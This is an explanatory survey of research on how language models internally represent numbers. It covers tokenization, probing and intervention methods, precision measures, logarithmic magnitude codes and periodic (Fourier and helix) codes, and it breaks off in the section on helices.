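# How precisely language models represent large numbers internally

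## How language models hold numbers, and how precision is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Unlike an ordinary computer program, it has no dedicated format for numbers. When a prompt contains 47,382,915, the network converts the digits into long vectors of activations, as it does with words, and does any arithmetic on those vectors. Researchers have found numbers represented as a position along one direction (a magnitude code), as angles on circles that repeat every 10 or every 100 (a periodic code), and as separate decimal digits (a digit code). The precision of these codes bears on why models often get the middle digits wrong when they answer a long sum or product directly, without a tool or written-out working.

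### How tokenizers split numbers

A language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as characters. A tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, and the model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. Early tokenizers cut numbers rather haphazardly because they built their vocabulary by merging character sequences that were frequent in the training text. Singh and Strouse showed in *Tokenization counts* (2024) that, as a result, GPT-3 could have a token for 710 but none for 711.

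Most later models split numbers into tokens in one of two ways. Meta's Llama 3 has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, and so do Microsoft's Phi 4 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, which Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) studied in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma use one token per digit, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen models, including Qwen3, as doing the same. Among commercial systems, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *1,729 vs. १७२९* that GPT-4o uses chunks of up to three digits and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses single digits. So 347 is one token for Llama 3 and three for Gemma, while any integer from 1,000 upwards takes more than one token in both.

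*IGC* (2025) describes how Llama 3.1 8B splits long numbers into three-digit chunks from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. The token 830 stands for 8.3 million in this number but 830 thousand in 830208. Its place value depends on how many digits follow, and that information is not yet available when the model processes 830.

Singh and Strouse measured how much accuracy models lose when the tokenizer cuts numbers into chunks from the left. They had the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add seven- to nine-digit numbers, written with and without commas, which force the tokenizer to cut from the right. With eight worked examples in the prompt, adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators worked about as well as commas for GPT-3.5, and padding the left-cut version with extra tokens did not help, so the alignment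 of the chunks looks like the cause. A model can therefore fail at long numbers for reasons that have little to do with how precisely it stores them.

### The residual stream and attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which maintain a vector called the residual stream at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The vector starts as the token's embedding. Each layer takes a linear projection of the vector and adds the result of its computation back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. A layer's output stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, enough to hold several representations of one number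 in different directions.

Within a layer, only attention moves information between positions. An attention head assigns weights to the current position and the ones before it, then copies a weighted mix of what they hold into the current position's residual stream. Information flows only forward, so a model computing 5678 + 1234 has to bring both operands from earlier positions to the position where it computes the answer. For short sums, that position is the last token of the prompt, according to *All for One* (2025).

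The model converts the final vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it, and runs again. It therefore writes a number from the most significant digit down, whereas schools teach addition starting from the units because carries move left. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) uses the example 147 + 255 = 402. The first digit is 4 instead of 3 only because 7 + 5 produces a carry, which raises the tens column from 9 to 10 and so produces a second carry.

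Tokenization affects how much of a number a model must produce in one pass. Llama 3 has to produce 402 as a single token, while a Gemma model can produce the 4 first and leave the other digits to later passes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that these are quite different tasks to learn. Gemma still cannot reliably compute the 4 without information from the units column.

### Probes and their controls

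To find out what a residual stream contains, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity from the activations. They run the language model on many prompts with known numbers, save the vector at a chosen layer and position, and fit a function from vector to number. The simplest probe is linear:

prediction = w · h + b

where h is the saved vector, w a list of fitted weights and b a constant. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, fitted probes like this to addition problems with operands of 2 to 10 digits. Their target was the base-2 logarithm of the number, since on the raw scale the few largest numbers would swamp the fit.

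A probe may learn the task itself rather than read out what the model represents. If the activations identify each input uniquely, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any labelling of the inputs. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by training probes on a real task, such as naming a word's part of speech, and on a control task that gives each word a random label, which a probe can get right only by memorising it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have got most of its real-task score by memorisation, although the two probes performed almost equally on that task.

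Work on numbers uses several versions of this check. Zhu and colleagues drew an unrelated random number for each problem, with as many digits as the operands, and trained probes to predict it. These probes did clearly worse than probes for the operands themselves. If the lengths had not matched, the operand probes might have done better just by detecting length. Zhu and colleagues also probed for the second operand at positions before it appears in the prompt, where the model cannot yet represent it, and the results were about as poor as for the random number.

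Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings among the numbers and, separately, replaced them with random noise. The probe's accuracy fell to zero in both cases. Their most demanding control, which seems essential for questions of precision, was to test on held-out numbers. Llama 3 has exactly one embedding for 42, so a probe trained on that embedding could have memorised it. They divided the integers from 0 to 999 into twenty parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the rest. Such a probe can succeed only if the embeddings follow a pattern that extends to numbers outside its training data.

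If a probe passes, its accuracy is a lower bound on what the activations contain, as Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues stress in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025). A probe that better matches how the model encodes numbers might recover much more. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, probed numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B. A single probe for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time, while separate probes for the digits, using the same activations, got every digit right about 91% of the time. In a small Llama model, Štefánik and colleagues recovered the preceding chunk of a long number 99% of the time with a probe built for numbers, but only about half the time at best with a general-purpose tool.

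This asymmetry matters throughout the subject because the usual evidence that precision falls as numbers grow is a drop in a probe's accuracy, and the probe itself may cause that drop. A lesser caution in the other direction is that the bound holds only for the kind of text the researchers tested. Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to ordinary prose.

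Probing also requires access to a model's activations, so nearly all the evidence comes from models with downloadable weights. Most of these have one to ten billion parameters, which is small compared with today's leading systems.

### Interventions

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers compiled a long list of information found in activations, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care in *Understanding AI from the Inside* about what conclusions to draw from its presence. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

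One common form is patching. Zhu and colleagues ran Mistral 7B on 5678 + 1234, and it answered 6912. They ran it again with 9999 in place of 5678 and saved the activations. Then they repeated the first run, but at layer 8 they replaced the vector at the digit 6 with the saved vector from the same position. The model answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. This is good evidence that the vector at that position supplies the hundreds digit to the computation.

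In the same experiments, a probe could read the first operand at every later position in the prompt, including positions that hold ordinary words, but patching the words had almost no effect on the answer. Patching mattered only at the number tokens, mainly in the earlier layers, and at the last token of the prompt, mainly in the later ones. As far as these tests can detect, the model does not use most of the copies a probe can find. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) also distinguishes probing, which tests whether information is present, from patching, which tests whether the output depends on it.

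A second form, steering, pushes the vector in a chosen direction instead of overwriting it. For instance, Štefánik and colleagues blended the activation with an artificial vector that their probe decodes as the correct answer, and checked whether this corrected the model's wrong answer.

Interventions also have limits, and a failed one is much less informative than a successful one. If a model holds a number in two forms and the researcher changes only one, the output may barely change even though the model uses both. Levy and Geva raise this possibility for their own results, and add that some of the information may have moved to another position before they intervened. A clumsy change can also break the model. When Zhu and colleagues steered the earliest layers of Mistral 7B, the model answered one sum with a string of nonsense characters.

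### Measures of precision

Papers on this subject report precision in several ways, and the choice can make the same activations look excellent or useless.

The most common measures are the correlation between predicted and true values and its relative R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean)

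A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The denominator grows with the spread of the dataset, so a wide range of numbers makes any given error look small.

Zhu and colleagues used numbers of 2 to 10 digits, with equally many of each length. On the log2 scale, where one unit (a bit) is a doubling, the true values in such a dataset have a standard deviation of about 8.6 bits. If a probe reached an R² of 0.998 on this scale, it would leave 0.2% of the variance unexplained. The square root of 0.002 is about 0.045, so the typical (root-mean-square) error would be 0.045 × 8.6, or about 0.39 bits. Since 2 to the power 0.39 is about 1.3, the probe would typically be off by roughly 30% of the value.

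On the same dataset, a probe that detected only how many digits a number has would score an R² of about 0.99. Distinguishing numbers of the same length, such as 10,000,000 and 99,999,999, could raise that score by only about 0.01. This is how the probes of Zhu and colleagues could have very high correlations even though their readings fell within 1% of the true value less than half the time.

Relative error, the size of the error divided by the true value, does not depend on the spread of the dataset, but it matters which average a paper reports. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) probed Mistral 7B on numbers of 2 to 9 digits and reported an R² above 0.998 and a median relative error of 2.3%. That error is far smaller than 30%, but the figures do not contradict each other. If the errors followed a bell curve, a median of 2.3% would correspond to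 an R² of about 0.99996, so either the true R² was well above 0.998 or it was lowered by a minority of large errors, which the median would not reflect. The paper's other results also show signs of imprecision. Across the models tested, comparing two numbers by their probed sizes was no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%.

For arithmetic, the stricter measures are exact recovery, the share of numbers for which a probe gets every digit right, and per-digit accuracy, the share of digits it gets right at each place. Guessing gets about one digit in ten right. Exact recovery falls as numbers get longer, even when per-digit accuracy is high. If a probe reads each digit correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it recovers 78% of eight-digit numbers exactly and 61% of sixteen-digit ones.

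Neither follows from relative error. Here are three possible readings of the number 40,000,217:

| Reading | Relative error | Digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 39,999,821 | 0.001% | 0 of 8 |
| 90,000,217 | 125% | 7 of 8 |
| 40,000,216 | 0.0000025% | 7 of 8 |

All three fail exact recovery. The first has no correct digits, but it would work very well for judging whether one number is larger than another. The second shows the effect of one wrong digit in a digit code. Relative error alone therefore can't show how many digits a model could write down correctly, and per-digit accuracy alone can hide a very large error in the number's size.

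### What longer numbers demand

An error of up to 1% in 47,382,915 means the value could be anywhere from about 46.9 million to 47.9 million. That range fixes the first digit and nearly fixes the second, but the other six could be almost anything.

Counting information leads to the same conclusion. Choosing among ten digits takes log2(10), or about 3.32, bits, where a bit is now the answer to a yes-or-no question rather than a doubling. An n-digit number therefore needs about 3.32n bits, which is about 26.6 for eight digits and 66 for twenty. A reading accurate to within 1% supplies between six and seven bits, whatever the number's length. To identify every digit from size alone, the relative error would have to shrink tenfold with each digit added.

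Storage capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle, because a vector with thousands of coordinates could in principle hold 66 bits many times over. Precision depends on the form in which a model keeps the number, how much noise that form carries, and whether later layers can read it.

The remaining questions are whether these representations become less precise as numbers grow, and whether any such loss causes wrong digits in the answers. Showing that precision falls would not show that it causes the errors, because a model could represent both operands exactly and still miss a carry, or represent them imprecisely in one form while computing with another. Probes on numbers of increasing length can address the first question, though they give only a lower bound on precision. The second requires interventions, or at least evidence that errors occur where lost precision would cause them rather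 than where missed carries would.

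## Size encoded along a line, linear or logarithmic

In a magnitude code, the further the residual stream extends along one direction, the larger the number. As a formula, the vector for a number x is

h(x) = c + g(x) · d + everything else

where c is a fixed starting point, d is the direction and g is a function that rises with x. If g(x) is proportional to x, the code is linear, and 2,000 lies midway between 1,000 and 3,000. If g(x) is proportional to log x, the code is logarithmic, and 2,000 lies midway between 1,000 and 4,000.

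Errors in reading off x come from the last term. The vector also holds information about neighbouring words, individual digits and much else, and anything with a component along d shifts the reading. These shifts look like noise, but there is little true randomness in them, because a model produces essentially the same activations each time it runs on the same prompt.

### How the scale determines precision

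Suppose the noise shifts the reading by a typical amount σ, the same for every number. The error in x is then roughly σ divided by the slope of g at x. The error is larger where numbers are closer together on the line, because the same shift covers more of them.

On a linear scale, g(x) = ax, the slope is a everywhere, so the error is σ/a whether x is 7 or 7 million. On a logarithmic scale, g(x) = a · log2(x), a shift of σ changes log2(x) by ε = σ/a, which multiplies or divides the estimate by 2^ε. For small ε, the relative error is about 0.69ε for every x, so the absolute error grows in proportion to x. Power laws, g(x) = a · x^β with β between 0 and 1, fall between the two.

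| Scale | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | constant | shrinks as 1/x |
| Power law with exponent β | grows as x^(1−β) | shrinks as 1/x^β |
| Logarithmic | grows as x | constant |

A logarithmic code with a typical error of 1% is off by half a unit at 50, so rounding the decoded value gives the right integer up to about 50, but rarely for much larger numbers.

The linear code looks better in this respect, but to distinguish every integer up to ten billion, it needs a line ten billion steps long, with each step larger than the noise. The logarithmic code covers the same range at 1% precision in about 2,300 steps, each the size of a typical error.

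### Reading the size and pushing it

Much of the later work starts from the log-scale probes of Zhu and colleagues, who studied Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral 7B on 1,000 addition problems for each operand length. At every layer they fitted a ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. They predicted each operand from the activations at its last digit, and the model's own answer from those at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of it. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half were ever within 1% of them.

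The errors changed with depth. At the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe gave similar readings for numbers of the same length, so it was mostly detecting how many digits the number had. The readings followed the true values closely by layer 10 but had scattered by layer 30. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number's size from its length and then refines it. The 13B model was no more precise than the 7B one. Mistral, which was much better at the sums, gave better readings on every measure.

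To test whether Mistral uses the direction their probe had found for the answer, they scaled it to unit length and added twice that vector to the residual stream at six consecutive layers, for every token the model generated. This worked best at layers 14 to 19, where it increased the model's answers to four-digit addition problems in 73% of cases. For example, it changed the answer to 2936 + 3519 from the correct 6455 to 12515. Adding the vector at layers 25 to 30 instead left the answer at 6455.

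This is decent evidence that the direction affects the answer, since the success rate was far higher than in a control that only scaled up the existing activations. But any larger answer counted as a success, whether it was larger by one or by thousands, so the experiment is very weak evidence of how finely the model distinguishes values along the direction.

### Linear or logarithmic

Zhu and colleagues showed that a weighted sum of activations predicts the *logarithm* of a number, which makes the code logarithmic in the sense used here. They did not report a comparison with the raw scale, so their results are weak evidence about the scale in either direction. Their title contains the word "linearly", and later papers often mistakenly cite them for the view that models space numbers evenly.

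AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tested how language models space numbers internally. They took numbers from clusters around successive powers of ten, put each at the end of a prompt that repeated other numbers (in the form "a=a, b=b, x="), and saved the vector at the final equals sign. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most. PCA isn't told which number each vector stands for. If the positions along this direction rose with the numbers, the model had something like a number line.

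To measure the scale, they fitted an index to the gaps between neighbouring clusters. The index is 10 on a linear scale, where each gap is ten times the one before, and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where the gaps are equal. An index below 1 means the model compresses large numbers more than a logarithm would. They repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), a supervised method that finds directions that predict the raw number.

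| Model | Order of numbers (PCA) | Order of letter strings (PCA) | Index (PCA) | Index (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The order columns give rank correlations, where 1 means perfect order. Numbers were not in order along Llama 3.1 8B's main direction, so its PCA index means little. For the other five models, the index ranges from 0.54 to 1.33, which is far closer to logarithmic than to linear. An index of 1.33 corresponds to a power law with an exponent of only 0.12.

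PLS gave higher values, but AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that this is an artefact, because a method fitted to the raw number will pick out whatever makes the line look straight. Their explanation seems right, although the estimate for Mistral was also very unstable (standard deviation 8.28).

The letter strings, which had as many tokens as the numbers, control for length. In Pythia and Mistral they lined up almost as well as the numbers did. This is a problem for the logarithmic reading, because the number of digits in x is roughly log10(x). A model that represented only the length of a string would place the powers of ten at equal intervals and score an index of 1.

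In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Jon-Paul Cacioli (2026) tested directly for a logarithmic code, using methods from psychophysics, the study of how perceived size relates to physical size. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the size of what they are judging. A logarithmic code with constant noise would produce this pattern.

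Cacioli placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five carrier sentences, averaged each number's vectors across the sentences, and measured the distance between every pair of numbers. He tested whether the 325 distances followed differences between the numbers, differences between their logarithms, or a power law. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the logarithmic scale fit the distances better than the linear one at all 16 layers in the second half of the network. At Llama's best layers, it accounted for 83–88% of the variance in the distances, against 14–32% for the linear scale. The fitted power-law exponent was about 0.01, which makes the curve nearly logarithmic. The logarithmic scale also fit better in Qwen 2.5 7B, though less closely than in the other two models.

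When Cacioli separated the effects of log size and digit count, log size accounted for 55–63% of the variance in distances and digit count for 8–15%. The number of tokens cannot explain the pattern in Llama 3, which uses a single token for each of 25 of the 26 values. Word frequency does not seem to be the cause either, since 26 nouns matched to the numbers for frequency showed no such gradient.

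Cacioli suggests that training produces a logarithmic scale because small numbers are more common in text than large ones. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of an integer n between 1 and 1,000 fell roughly as n to the power −0.77. According to efficient coding theory, a system with limited capacity should represent most precisely the values it encounters most often, and for a distribution of about this shape the best scale is close to logarithmic. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has trained a model on text with a different distribution of numbers to see whether the scale changes.

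Cacioli reconciles the two camps by noting that a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so linear probes can succeed on it. That is true of such curves, but the two camps barely conflict. He credits Zhu and colleagues with finding that linear targets worked better than logarithmic ones, though all their probes had logarithmic targets.

In a follow-up, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Cacioli examined the points where numbers gain a digit. In all six models he tested, at every layer in the analysis, log distance plus a fixed jump between 9 and 10 fitted better than log distance alone. Adding the jump explained a further 5–27% of the variance. Llama 3 showed the jump even though 9 and 10 are both single tokens in its vocabulary.

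The jump at 100 was larger still. For numbers from 70 to 130, log distance alone reached a rank correlation of only 0.44 with the actual distances at Llama's best layer and 0.14 at Mistral's, and adding the jump raised these to 0.68 and 0.32. There was little or no jump at 15 or 150, where numbers gain no digit. The line is thus logarithmic across several orders of magnitude, but over short stretches it has jumps, and log size may explain rather little of the distance between neighboring numbers.

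*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds some evidence from quantities with units. It reports that regressions on 5,000 comparisons recovered the difference between two quantities much more accurately on a log scale than on a raw one. This test favours the log scale to begin with, because a few huge values dominate any regression on raw quantities.

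The evidence favours a roughly logarithmic scale, at least up to 1,000. If the noise is about constant along that scale, the absolute error of the size code should grow in proportion to the number. None of the spacing experiments shows how large that error is, because precision depends on both the spacing and the noise, and averaging over sentences removes much of the noise.

### Telling close numbers apart

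Yuchi and colleagues come closer to measuring the noise. They gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters pairs of numbers, one of them in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, and fitted linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. The median error in Mistral 7B was 2.3% on these synthetic prompts, which all had the same wording. On numbers in scientific papers, the median error rose to 19.06% and R² fell to 0.51.

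Yuchi and colleagues attribute the better figure to overfitting to a narrow prompt format. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals did badly on scientific notation (R² of 0.56), and one trained only on scientific notation did even worse on decimals (0.34), although a probe trained on both handled both well. They suggest that numbers in real papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces. An error of around 20% is probably more realistic for a single linear probe on ordinary text.

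Ranking each pair of numbers by their probed sizes became less accurate once the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and accuracy fell to chance when they differed by about 15% (a base-2 log ratio of 0.2).

This threshold is surprisingly high. If errors followed a bell curve with a median of 2.3% and were independent for the two numbers, the probe would correctly rank 99.8% of pairs that differ by 15%. So the other models must have had much larger errors, or a minority of pairs did, or the probes' estimates were consistently higher for one notation than for the other. Such an offset alone would make the probes misrank about half of the close pairs, since every pair mixed the two notations.

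Other probes did better on the same pairs. A probe trained to predict the ratio of the two numbers from the last token of the prompt was more accurate in every model than subtracting one probed size from the other. A classifier trained to identify the larger number scored between 93.5% and 98.9% overall, and in four of the seven open models it was much better on close pairs. The activations therefore contain finer information about relative size than the two separately probed sizes provide. The models may have compared the numbers digit by digit instead of by their positions on a line.

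Comparisons based on probed sizes were about as accurate for long numbers as for short ones, over a range of 2 to 9 digits. A logarithmic code would produce this result, because the ratio between two numbers determines how hard they are to tell apart. On a linear scale with constant noise, longer numbers would be easier to rank. The test is coarse, though, because two random numbers of the same length usually differ by a lot.

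The models' answers are a poor guide to how they encode size. When asked which of two numbers was larger, after one worked example, the open models were right only 50–70% of the time. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second number, apparently because the second number was correct in the example. GPT-4.1 scored 94%, and most of its errors were on pairs of numbers that were close together.

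In his Weber's-law study, Cacioli asked models to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama 3's accuracy rose from 75% when one quantity was 5% larger to 89% when it was three times as large. He estimated that Llama needs a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart. This is within the human range, but the confidence interval runs from 4% to 36%. Noise in how the model places quantities along a size line can hardly explain why it got 11% of the threefold comparisons wrong. Those errors more likely come from parsing the expressions or from the format of the question.

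His interventions showed that Llama did not rely on the size code at the layer where its logarithmic spacing was clearest, at least along the direction he tested. Pushing the model's activations along the size direction at layer 5 shifted its answers about four times as much as pushing them in random directions. At layer 23, where the spacing was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. He found the size direction by fitting 4,096 weights to 26 numbers, so many other directions would have fitted equally well.

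### Quantities a model works out for itself

The numbers so far were mostly ones the model had just read, but a model also has to represent numbers it has yet to write. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) had Llama 2 7B continue series of numbers, and tried to predict the next number from the model's activations before it wrote any of that number.

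Their probe has two parts, much like scientific notation. One classifies the order of magnitude, and the other estimates the value on that scale. The first part was right more than 90% of the time across series whose values ranged from within ±1 to within ±10,000. For the series within ±1, the probe's estimate of the model's single most likely continuation had a mean squared error of 0.015. That is a typical error of about 0.12, compared with about 0.25 for guessing the average of the series. The estimate is clearly informative, but it is rarely accurate beyond the first decimal place.

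Piskorz and colleagues conclude that the model does much of the work of predicting a number before it starts writing. But their probe is a neural network that takes in eight layers at once, and these layers also contain information about the series itself. The probe may therefore have learned to do some of the forecasting, and its success does not show that the size lies along a line.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026), which Anthropic first published online in October 2025, gives the most detailed picture of how a model represents a quantity. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, although it receives only tokens.

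The model stores this count along a twisting curve, not a straight line, even though a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 in lines of text up to 150 characters long. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150. It needs six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. Replacing the activations within those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed where the model put the line break, so the model uses the curve.

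They explain the curve as a way to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. Fitting 150 counts on a straight line takes either a very long line or steps so small that noise blurs neighbouring counts together. Vectors far out on a long line point in nearly the same direction, so they become hard to tell apart once the transformer rescales the residual stream, which it does before using it. A curve that winds through several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors longer.

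Even so, the count is imprecise. Probes that chose among the 150 possible counts had a typical error of 5 characters. Ten learned features together covered the range, each active over a band of counts, and the bands were wider at larger counts. This suggests that resolution is coarser there, as it would be on a compressed scale. But the reported error is a single figure for the whole range, so it is unknown how fast precision falls as the count grows.

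Individual neurons show a similar pattern for written numbers. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined 17 models of up to 72 billion parameters and found neurons strongly tuned to a number's size in all of them. Some respond more strongly as numbers grow, while others respond most to an intermediate size and less to smaller or larger numbers. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with size finds only the first kind, so it tends to make the encoding look linear even when neurons that peak at different sizes, with overlapping ranges, encode part of the information.

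### Whether the probe or the model is imprecise

A probe's accuracy is a lower bound on how precisely the model represents a number, so the low precision in these studies may come from the linear probes rather than the models. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained small neural networks, with 256 hidden units, on the same activations. These did no better than the linear probes.

That result counts against AlQuabeh and colleagues' suggestion that linear probes miss large numbers because the scale bends. The probes were already trained to predict the logarithm, and a small network could easily have learned any slight bend that remained. The result is only weak evidence about codes that repeat, such as waves with a period of 10, because a general-purpose network would probably need far more than the 7,200 training problems to learn such a code from scratch for ten-digit numbers. Even the linear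 probes had to fit 4,096 weights to those problems, so some of their error may come from the fitting itself.

Other evidence suggests that the probes understate what the models hold. Kadlčík and colleagues recovered exact values from embeddings, and Štefánik and colleagues from later layers, both using probes built from sine waves. Zhu and colleagues also got exact results by patching single digits, which would be hard to explain if the model represented only a number's approximate size.

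Models may store the missing detail in a direction other than size. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the directions that Qwen2.5-Math uses for the numbers 1 to 9. The direction that separates odd from even was at 88.8 degrees to the size direction, almost a right angle. Whether a number is odd depends only on its last digit, which is the first digit a logarithmic size code loses as numbers grow. A probe that reads only the size direction would miss this information, however precisely the model stored it.

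## Numbers encoded as waves and helices

A periodic code is best at storing a number's last digit. It represents the number as an angle on a circle, and counting upwards moves the angle round. If the circle repeats after T numbers, the number x has an angle of 360° × x/T, which a model can store as two coordinates:

cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T)

On a circle of period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 3,427 all have an angle of 252°, so the angle gives a number's last digit but not its size. As the number x increases, each coordinate of its point on the circle follows a wave that repeats every T numbers, where T is the period. This is why papers call such representations sinusoidal or Fourier features. A shorter period means a higher frequency.

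### Combining circles

Suppose noise shifts each angle by a root-mean-square 5° and follows a bell curve. On a circle of period 10, neighbouring integers are 36° apart, so a reading is wrong only if the noise exceeds 18°, which happens about 0.03% of the time. On a circle of period 100, neighbours are 3.6° apart, and the same noise gives the wrong integer about 72% of the time.

The two circles work much better together. If the period-10 circle gives a last digit of 7, the period-100 circle only has to distinguish between 7, 17, 27 and so on up to 97. These ten candidates are 36° apart, so noise causes an error only about 0.03% of the time. A circle of period 1,000 can add the hundreds digit in the same way. Each extra digit takes one more circle and adds about 0.03 percentage points to the chance of an error, whereas on a line it requires ten times the precision. At this noise level, twenty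 circles would recover every digit of a twenty-digit number about 99.4% of the time.

So precision need not fall much as numbers grow, provided each power of ten has its own circle. Otherwise, the code becomes ambiguous. If the longest period is 100, for example, then 14, 114 and 214 have the same angle on every circle. A rough size code could tell them apart, since it would only have to be right to within 50. A 2% error would be small enough for numbers up to about 2,500.

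Language models also use periods such as 2, 5 and 20. These don't extend the range of numbers that can be told apart, because the whole pattern still repeats every 100, but they make the representation more tolerant of noise. Neighbouring numbers are 72° apart on a circle of period 5, and odd and even numbers are on opposite sides of a circle of period 2. Together these two circles determine the last digit, and the noise could double to 10° before errors became as common as in the example above. Once the last digit is known, only two positions are possible on the period-20 circle, and they are on opposite sides. Knowing which is correct leaves five candidates on the period-100 circle, spaced 72° apart.

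Periods with no common factor would cover a much larger range, equal to their product. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) cites an experiment in which transformers given rotations of periods 5, 7, 11 and 13 copied strings of up to 5,005 symbols. But small misreadings of such a code cause large errors. If a model stored numbers with those four periods, misreading the period-5 circle by one step would change the number by at least 1,001, compared with a change of one for the same misreading of the period-10 circle in a code with decimal periods.

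### Long waves for size, short waves for remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, showed that a language model uses such waves to add. They further trained GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260, in prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93." It then got 99.74% of new sums right.

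Zhou and colleagues treated each layer as if it were the last and converted its output into scores for the possible answers. Some layers gave high scores to all numbers near 108, the correct answer. Others gave high scores to all even numbers, or to all numbers with the same last digit. A Fourier transform of these scores, which splits a pattern into waves of different periods, showed strong peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

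The long waves mostly conveyed the rough size of the answer. A wave of period 520 has such a broad peak that the model can hardly centre it on exactly 108, but it raises the scores of nearby numbers. The short waves then pick out one of them.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of the model's layers. They did this separately for attention and for the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the small networks in each layer that process one position at a time. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

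| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods above 10.4 | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Periods of 10.4 or less | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the explanation. Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without the short waves in attention, the answers were off by less than 6.

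Models without the extra training also tend to miss by multiples of 10. Zhou and colleagues found that such misses made up 93% of wrong answers for GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), 87% for Google's PaLM 2 and all of them for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model that reads its short waves correctly and its long ones badly would make errors like these. The pattern is weak evidence by itself, though, because failing to carry a 1 into the tens column also makes an answer wrong by 10.

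### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the circles with a size code in a single formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that the residual stream at the token for a number a is approximately

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

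where C is a fitted matrix that turns these nine values into a full-length vector. A line plus one circle gives an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. With four circles and one shared line, the shape is a helix in a looser sense.

The periods 2, 5 and 10 were chosen because they stood out in a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations, and 100 was chosen partly because people write numbers in base ten. The peak at period 2 appeared when the numbers 0 to 359 were analysed but disappeared when 360 was added. The later interventions are therefore better evidence for these periods than the Fourier peaks are.

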